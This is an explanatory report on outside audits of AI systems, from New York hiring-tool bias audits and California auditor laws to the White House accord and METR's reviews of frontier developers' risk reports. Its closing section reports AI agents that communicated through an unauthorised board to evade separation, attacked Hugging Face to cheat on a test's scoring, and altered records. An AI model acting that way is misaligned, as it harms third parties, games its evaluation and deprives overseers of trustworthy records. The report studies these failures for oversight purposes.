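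Missing information is a more serious problem. In 83% of the 116 audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants are missing the information, the group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

selected ÷ (applied + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

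At both limits, all the people with missing data belong to the group; the tool rejected them all at the lower limit and selected them all at the upper limit. If the example audit also had 50 applicants of unknown sex, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 16% (24/150) to 49% (74/150). Dividing by the men's 30% gives a ratio between 0.53 and 1.64, before allowing for sampling error.

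With this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

Some of the data had little to do with real hiring. Of the 44 reports that contained the 116 audits, 16% used test data. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which would make the groups look similar whatever the tool did. In another, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. When auditors combined historical data from several employers, readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit.

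Auditors applied even the simple impact ratio formula inconsistently. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1.00 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1.00, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the highest rate. The law also requires the date the employer began using the tool, but 86% of the audits did not give it.

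### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the Department. The Department had also found only one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

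The Comptroller said the difference arose because the Department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. These omissions matter because the law leaves so much to the employer. Job applicants rarely know whether an employer uses a covered tool, so few can complain. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

The Department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. A demonstration could help show whether an employer has wrongly decided that its tool is exempt, which nobody can learn from a website.

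In 2026 the Department changed more than the audit requirements did. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) described a larger budget, more staff, a new Research and Analytics Division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Algorithmic decisions are one of several Department priorities, which also include hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

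New York City also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees. The law does not change what private employers must audit or publish.

### Whether narrow audits were better than none

Groves and colleagues conclude that the law failed to create an effective system of audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software their audit company built to help employers comply, and list problems with the law's data requirements, the groups it covers and the impact ratio.

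The best argument for the law is that it required employers to publish figures that outsiders could examine, which a certificate stating that a tool had "passed" would not have allowed. Employers previously had no general duty to publish selection rates by sex and race for these tools. Because the city fixed the formulas and required the number of applicants, Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits in one dataset and recalculate the results. They could also detect missing data, because employers had to disclose it.

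The law may also have discouraged some employers from using the tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped using them even though the city was not enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is unknown whether applicants benefited, because employers do not have to publish the same figures for human recruiters.

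The critics have the stronger case on whether the law protects applicants. The audits are too few and too selective to show how hiring tools in New York treat people or whether discrimination has fallen. Their figures share a format, but an audit of one employer's applicants and an audit of randomly generated scores can produce identical tables. The law's defenders are right that a flawed public figure is more useful than a private one, if readers can see how the auditor calculated it.

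Several of the faults would be fairly easy to correct. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them in a single public register, and that each audit identify the version of the tool and the period its data covers. They also recommend keeping old audits online, since some employers replaced theirs with the next year's at the same web address. But a register would not settle which employers need an audit. To settle that, the city would have to define a covered tool by what the software does, or require employers to declare any such software they use but consider exempt.

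Without waiting for the city to change the rules, the example firm could give each customer a table of that customer's own applicants at the cut-off the customer uses, with a 95% interval for every ratio and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. An employer with 500 applicants would see that its ratio of 0.80 is weak evidence on its own, and could consider it alongside the paired-CV test results.

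## What an outside audit adds to an internal review

The example firm already tests its own tool and has a second employee check the results. An employer could reasonably ask what it gains from having an outsider review the same records months later.

### What insiders do better

Internal reviewers usually know more than an outsider can learn in a few weeks. They can ask an engineer why a scoring rule changed, read customer complaints as they arrive, and examine versions that the firm abandoned. They can also see test results before a release. The test of change 105 ended at 14:31 and the release was at 16:20, so staff had almost two hours to act on a bad result. An auditor who opens the file in January can only report what happened. Auditors also usually have no power to stop a release and can only refuse to give a clean opinion.

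The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Workday, argues against relying on outside audits. It told a California senator in August that companies with high-risk AI should run risk management programmes and write impact assessments. An impact assessment is a company's own analysis of how a system could harm people and what the company will do about it. The group points out that companies already write them in other fields, such as privacy.

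These are good reasons to have an internal review, but from outside, the employer still cannot tell a careful review from a careless one. The reviewer may also work for someone who wants the release to go ahead. In a firm of 15 people, the employee who approves releases may have to tell the founder that an urgent fix for the largest customer must wait.

Insiders can also miss problems without being under any pressure. The example firm could have found its four late or missing tests by starting from the hosting company's log, as the auditor did, but nobody there had a reason to doubt the firm's own spreadsheet.

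### What other people can do with a signed conclusion

An outside auditor produces a conclusion that people who don't know the firm can use. An employer can ask for it before signing a contract, and an insurer before setting a premium. A regulator can use it to decide which companies to examine first, and a court can weigh it as evidence. They can give it more weight than the firm's own claims because the auditor has less to gain from a good result and may lose a licence, an accreditation or future clients by signing a false one.

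The auditor also uses criteria that the company cannot quietly change. Some come from outside the company, such as a law or an international standard. The example firm wrote its own promise to employers, but once an auditor has accepted the wording, the firm can't drop an inconvenient part of the test halfway through the year. An internal team can revise its test plan at any time without customers knowing.

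Finally, an auditor has to report what the audit could not cover, while an internal memo may leave out a question because nobody had time to look into it. California law now requires auditors to report these gaps in some AI audits.

### What a report must contain in California

California's AB 1405 became Chapter 178 of the state's 2026 laws in September. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires an auditor to give the audited company a six-part report. The table applies those parts to the example firm, using the results of the earlier audit.

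| Required content | What the report on the example firm might contain |
|---|---|
| Scope and objectives | Whether the firm tested each of its 240 changes in 2026 before release |
| Results, and the documents needed to show their basis | 236 changes have a test file from before release, one test was late and three are missing; the release log and the auditor's comparison are attached |
| Measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, if appropriate | Make the release software reject any version without a test file, and name a deputy tester for holidays |
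| Whether the company adopted and followed its internal safety standards, as far as they are in scope | The firm had a testing rule all year and broke it four times |
| Limitations, including matters in scope that the auditor did not assess and material gaps in evidence or access | The auditor repeated only five tests and relied on the firm's raw scores for 20 others |
| A signed and dated statement that the audit met the act's requirements | The auditor's signature and the date |

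The fifth part protects readers the most. If the firm refused to hand over its August logs, the auditor would have to report the gap, and a customer who read the report could ask about it. But this duty to report covers only matters within the audit's scope. A firm that expects problems with its August records could ask for an audit of September to December, and the auditor would not have to explain why the period starts in September.

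The act also requires the auditor to give the report only to the audited company, and does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. An employer in California will therefore need to ask for the full report, since the company could quote the favourable results and leave out the limitations. In New York, by contrast, the audit summary for a hiring tool is public but contains little about how the auditor worked. Under AB 1405, the auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least 10 years, which would help an investigator if someone later disputed the results.

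The act may not apply to the example firm's audit. It covers audits of "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The firm's promise to test every change comes from its contracts, so the act probably wouldn't cover an audit of that promise alone. It might cover the same audit if the firm also relied on the test to comply with California's discrimination law. Sending pairs of CVs to the tool is harder to fit into the definition, because it measures the tool's behaviour rather than a control.

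### Registration, independence and accountants

The state's Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors will pay an annual fee that covers the cost of the scheme, and must show their registration number in advertisements.

To register, an auditor gives the agency its contact details, any certifications, the California laws it audits against, and a service description of up to 500 words. It must also supply its standard operating procedure, with trade secrets blacked out if it wishes. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The act does not require an exam or minimum experience, and the registry must carry a notice that a listing is not an endorsement by the state.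 Registration therefore helps customers identify an auditor and complain about it, but does not guarantee that the auditor is competent.

The independence rules are stricter. An auditor may not audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. It may not evaluate a system or control that it materially designed, built or ran, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The audit team must also collectively have the knowledge the audit requires.

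Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit, but they may once it ends. An earlier draft would have extended the ban for 12 months afterward. Without that waiting period, an auditor who hopes to work for an AI developer has a reason not to annoy it. New York's rule for hiring tools likewise covers employment only during the audit.

The act allows the audited company to pay its auditor. Reasonable compensation for an audit does not by itself count as a prohibited interest, and the company can choose any registered auditor.

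Licensed accountants must register too, but the act deems them to meet its requirements on independence and report contents if they address the required subject matter and follow their profession's own rules, including the AICPA's code of conduct and attestation standards. This avoids making accountants follow two overlapping sets of rules, but an accountant's report could look different from the one in the table. For example, accountants generally keep recommendations apart from their conclusion, so a reader may not find suggested remedies next to each deficiency.

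Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor. The act protects auditors' own employees who do so, and they are the most likely to know that a test never took place. The agency can investigate and can remove an auditor from the registry, after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. If it finds that an accountant in good standing broke the rules, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. Whether this works will depend on how many complaints the agency investigates. The act does not require it to investigate any, and a complaint-based system worked poorly in New York.

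### California's voluntary scheme and the industry's objections

A companion law, SB 813, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates a more selective status for auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing methods to measure them. By January 2028, the agency must publish its application requirements and the criteria for judging applicants, and set out procedures for suspending a designation. Possible grounds for suspension include false statements in an audit report, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

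A designated organisation may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. An earlier draft of the law excluded any organisation financially dependent on the company. A strict reading of that rule might have disqualified every auditor paid by its client. The final law bars operational and managerial dependence, and leaves the agency to consider whether an organisation keeps money from affecting its judgement.

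*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. Companies can develop or sell AI in California without hiring a designated organisation or undergoing an audit. An audit gives developers less legal protection than certification would have under the bill's first version, which would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified its product. Someone suing over an injury would have had to overcome that presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI.

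The Business Software Alliance opposed the bill in its letter of 25 August, which addressed the previous day's draft. It welcomed some late changes, including the removal of a proposed state commission and of a plan for the state to write minimum safety standards, but still had five objections.

One objection was that the scheme is premature. California has no general requirement for private companies to audit their AI, and the legislature had not decided which uses need an outside check or what the check should examine. Choosing approved auditors now could favour particular methods before anyone knows which work best. This objection has some merit, because studies of auditing tools are still producing surprising results. But if a state waits until audits are compulsory before deciding who is competent to do them, it would have to introduce the audits and approve the auditors in a hurry.

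The group also objected that the bill set few minimum qualifications. Applicants did not need a minimum amount of experience, a record of similar work, accreditation or independently validated methods. The legislature later added the rules on payment and tightened the wording, so that the agency must consider whether an organisation "meets" the criteria rather than whether it is capable of meeting them. The legislature did not require accreditation or a minimum amount of experience, though the agency still could. On this point, acting on the industry's criticism would make the scheme stricter.

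Its third objection was that California might diverge from international standards. The law requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and where possible to accept reports companies have already commissioned for similar purposes. That should help a small firm avoid paying for two audits of the same controls, although "where practicable" gives the agency a lot of discretion.

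The fourth concerned lawsuits. The bill did not explain who "identifies" a standard or how a court would know which one applied. The group feared that once courts could consider audits, companies would buy them as a legal defense, making a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. It asked for a guarantee that nobody could use the absence of an audit to prove negligence. The final law does not create liability solely because a company failed to follow a standard, but it does not address what a court may infer from the lack of an audit. The group's worry seems justified, though such pressure is also one of the few reasons for a company to volunteer.

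The last objection was that impact assessments are preferable to outside audits. Companies can do both, since an auditor can use an impact assessment as evidence, and a company that has never written one would be hard to audit.

### Does independence change what auditors report?

The best evidence comes from factories rather than AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Certain industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

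The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a different audit system. They chose the auditor for each of those plants at random, and the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of being paid by the plant. Independent technical staff later repeated the measurements at some of the plants, without telling the auditors in advance which ones. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The other 240 plants kept the old system, and the researchers measured pollution there too, to check the accuracy of the audit reports.

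Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a reading met the standard when it did not. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character or skill.

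Changing how auditors got their work and pay also led plants to pollute less. Average pollution in the reformed group fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants reduced their emissions. A standard deviation measures how much plants differ from one another, so this was a modest fall for the typical plant.

This strongly supports the claim that independence matters, but the experiment tested all the reforms together, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. A government that adopts only one of these reforms should not expect the full effect.

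The results apply best to AI audits whose measurements a second person can repeat. For example, two auditors who check the same release log for missing bias tests should find the same four exceptions, so a regulator could easily catch an auditor who reported none. Impact ratios can also be recalculated if the data is available. But two honest experts may disagree about whether a developer's safety plan is adequate, so a second opinion would not show that the first was dishonest.

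Repeat checks do not have to be numerous. Suppose an auditor claims to have examined 25 of the example firm's test files but invented the findings for five. If a second auditor re-examines five of the 25 at random, the chance of picking none of the invented ones is about 29%:

(20/25) × (19/24) × (18/23) × (17/22) × (16/21) ≈ 0.29

The auditor would therefore have a 71% chance of getting caught, and the check would cost a fifth as much as repeating the whole examination. This assumes that the second auditor recognises an invented finding, which is likely if the finding concerns a missing file but less likely if it is an opinion.

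In Gujarat, the regulator received every report and could punish the worst polluters, so accurate reports gave plants a reason to clean up. When a voluntary AI audit goes only to the company, no regulator sees the report. Random assignment also requires enough auditors who can all do the same job. Many people can measure dust in a chimney, but far fewer can assess whether a frontier model's safeguards work, and some of those have worked for the developers or hope to. Indian pollution audits in 2009 may also have been more corrupt than the AI audits that large companies buy today. The 59% and 7% figures show how wrong reports can become when nobody checks them, but they don't estimate how often AI auditors mislead.

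### How companies end up with a favourable auditor

The market can produce lenient reports even when auditors are honest. Suppose one auditor in five would overlook the missing August tests. If a regulator assigned the auditor at random, the example firm would have a 20% chance of getting one who missed them. If the firm could first ask five auditors how they work, the chance that at least one of them would miss the tests is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The firm might choose that auditor only because they quoted a low price and asked for little evidence. Customers would see one clean report and not know about the other four quotes.

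Competition on price can have the same effect. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit business A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by not doing the work properly. Audit businesses have a commercial interest in rules that exclude cheaper rivals, but the argument fits what happened in Gujarat.

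Advising a client creates a different conflict of interest. If a consultancy designs the example firm's bias test and then audits it, an unfavourable opinion would criticise its own work and might lose it the next consulting contract. AB 1405 forbids auditors from auditing systems and controls they materially designed, but the report it requires includes suggested remedies. An auditor can probably recommend stopping releases that lack a test file and still audit the firm, but one that builds the software to stop them should not audit that software the following year. A small firm with few suppliers to choose from can avoid the problem by deciding at the start who will advise and who will audit.

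The shortage of experts makes each of these problems harder to solve. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to test controls and evidence, and neither group is automatically qualified for the whole job. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance. A mixed team can cover both areas, but it costs more, and the accountant who signs the report may be unable to judge the technical specialist's work.

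One response is accreditation, in which an accreditation body checks the staff, methods and handling of conflicts of interest at the certification bodies that examine companies. This gives buyers some assurance about the auditor, so they don't have to investigate it themselves. Accreditation is weaker than the Gujarat reforms because the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and because the accreditation body usually reviews a sample of files rather than measuring the system again.

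Professional supervision did not prevent one of the worst recent cases in financial auditing. The accounting firm BF Borgers was registered with the PCAOB, the regulator whose standards it claimed to follow. In May 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the firm and its owner over failures in audits and reviews that formed part of more than 1,500 company filings. The Commission found that staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new work. The firm and its owner agreed to pay a combined $14 million and accepted a permanent ban on practising before the Commission.

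In March 2026, TechCrunch reported that an anonymous writer had accused Delve, a startup that sells compliance software, of giving customers fabricated evidence and relying on auditors who approved reports without proper checks. Delve called the accusations misleading. It said that independent licensed auditors, not Delve, issue the compliance reports, and that it supplies templates rather than finished evidence.

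A buyer can look for signs that an auditor did the work. A useful report describes the particular system, names the records the auditor examined and gives the results of individual tests. If the description would fit any company and every test has the same result, the buyer should ask to speak to the auditor. The example firm could make its own report more credible, without waiting for a law, by fixing the fee in advance, letting a few customers choose the auditor from a shortlist, and paying a second auditor to re-examine five of the files.

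### The White House accord

The largest AI developers have now promised to use outside auditors as well. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the two-page accord, which asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. The company first monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that the models do not hack other systems. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An "independent external auditor or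 evaluator" separately assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Finally, an independent board committee oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved.

Under this arrangement, the internal team can act during training, and the outside auditor can tell the board if that team is not doing its job. But checking whether controls work "as intended" leaves the company to decide what they are for, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control worked as intended. The four layers also include no report to the public or to a regulator, so the main reader would be a committee of the company's own board.

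Desai welcomes the accord but objects that it does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, and independent checks on the auditors. Schellman would probably benefit from such rules because it already holds accreditations. That is a reason to examine the details of any rules it proposes, but the accord does leave these questions open.

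*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, although its text acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the agreement morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Illinois act, by contrast, will legally require the largest developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028.

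In December, the companies agreed on the first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. The list of companies includes SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
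| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene the independent board committee to check on progress |

The auditors have no deadline. The order is also awkward, because the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors would check. That could be useful if an auditor points out that a draft standard is too vague to test. But an auditor who helps write the standard would later be judging its own work, a conflict that AB 1405 prohibits and the accord does not mention.

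## What outside reviews of the largest AI developers established

Some of the companies that signed the accord had already let outsiders examine evidence that the public cannot see. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, did much of this work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Later that year, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and OpenAI invited two METR staff to investigate a serious incident.

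### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, so that readers can compare a visit of a few days with a study of several months. The level is higher when the auditor has more access, examines more of the company and relies less on the company's unverified claims.

| Level | What the auditor does | Confidence | Recommended use |
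|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly examines a particular system | Lowest | A baseline for frontier AI now |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Higher | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Higher still | Not yet feasible |
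| AAL-4 | Gathers enough evidence to rule out any deception that would matter to the conclusion | Highest | Not yet feasible |

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor cannot rule out that the company is lying. A developer could, for example, hand over genuine records for one model and not mention a more capable one that its staff use. AAL-4 is more demanding than an accountant's reasonable assurance, which leaves some chance of missing a carefully planned fraud. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for the research and trials that would make the top two levels possible.

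The paper also recommends auditing whole companies, since a model can cause harm before its release if employees already use it. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Three of the paper's listed contributors work at METR, which would be an obvious candidate to carry out such audits.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

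The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, mentioned earlier, will make part of this a legal duty for "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must hire a third party every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

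The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks, and to publish a report with each new model. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

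The yearly audit does not have to cover the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, because that duty is in a different section. The audit also does not cover everyday harms. If the company that rents a model to the example firm publishes a clean report, an employer will learn nothing from it about how the hiring tool ranks women.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Unlike California, Illinois does not set up a registry of auditors.

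The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published under the act. But it may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict taking notes and copying or removing documents. These restrictions protect trade secrets and security, but an auditor who cannot keep copies will find it harder to defend a disputed finding.

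The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and any recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority
- the people who carried out the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages such conflicts
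- the method and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact trade secrets, information that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and information that another law requires it to withhold. If it can do so safely, it must describe what it removed and why.

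The act does not give state officials a clear right to demand an unredacted copy of the report. They can ask for access, but the developer may also redact the version they receive. The drafters evidently expected officials to hold some unredacted copies, because another provision exempts any in the state's possession from freedom of information requests.

A finding that a developer "substantially complied" means that its framework exists, covers the ten topics in the act and broadly describes what the company does. This is useful because the public otherwise has only the company's word that it follows its framework. But the company writes the framework itself. The act requires it to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities but doesn't say where to set them, and it sets no maximum level of risk. A developer could therefore set lax thresholds, follow them all year and get a clean report.

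The act also does not define "substantially". If a developer assessed 11 of its 12 new models before release, one auditor might call that substantial compliance and another might not. The description of deviations will therefore usually be more informative than the overall conclusion.

The rule against misleading statements could broaden what auditors examine. If a developer announces that its models pose little risk, the auditor may have to assess whether the developer had reasonable grounds for saying so, although the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. METR has already faced a similar question at Anthropic.

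### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In its February 2026 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion in May but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because no one had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research since its release.

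In its next report, a 186-page document published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company acknowledged in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models might have more hidden capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed.

METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their work.

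The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to safeguards and alignment training. Because the conclusion rests mainly on limited capabilities, it becomes less reliable with each more capable model. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

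The internal version of the report also contained examples, missing from the public version, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

If AI speeds up the development of better AI, a company has less time to find and fix problems in each new model. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

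In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with 1.97, but it hid how close Anthropic was to its threshold.

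Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

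The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

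Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have access to far less than METR did. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

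Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. But outside researchers can't propose better interpretations without seeing the evidence.

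METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) applied these findings to the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low in mid-July, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

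Anthropic had just told investors, in a filing for its share offering, that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than its observations of current ones. The timing does not prove that METR's work caused the change.

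### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) discloses the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

| Term | What applied |
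|---|---|
| People | Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation |
| Time on site | Six days over three visits |
| Scope | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour, for a period that OpenAI set as 26 June to 13 July |
| Evidence | More than 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, and conversations with staff |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |
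| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could describe the scope and terms |

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It invited the investigators back after they asked how it had put the data together, and again after they pointed out that the data was incomplete. The extra time also let the investigators correct a mistake. They had thought one word in the messages was the name of a project phase, and discovered only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

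Even so, there was far too much material for three people to read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small part of the relevant activity, and the AI agents under investigation had altered some of the records.

The investigators could not query the unreleased OpenAI model responsible for most of the activity, as Goyal and colleagues noted. They could read its written reasoning, but they could not change one detail of the situation to see whether the model would behave differently. Their explanation of the agents' motives is therefore less well supported than their counts of agents and messages.

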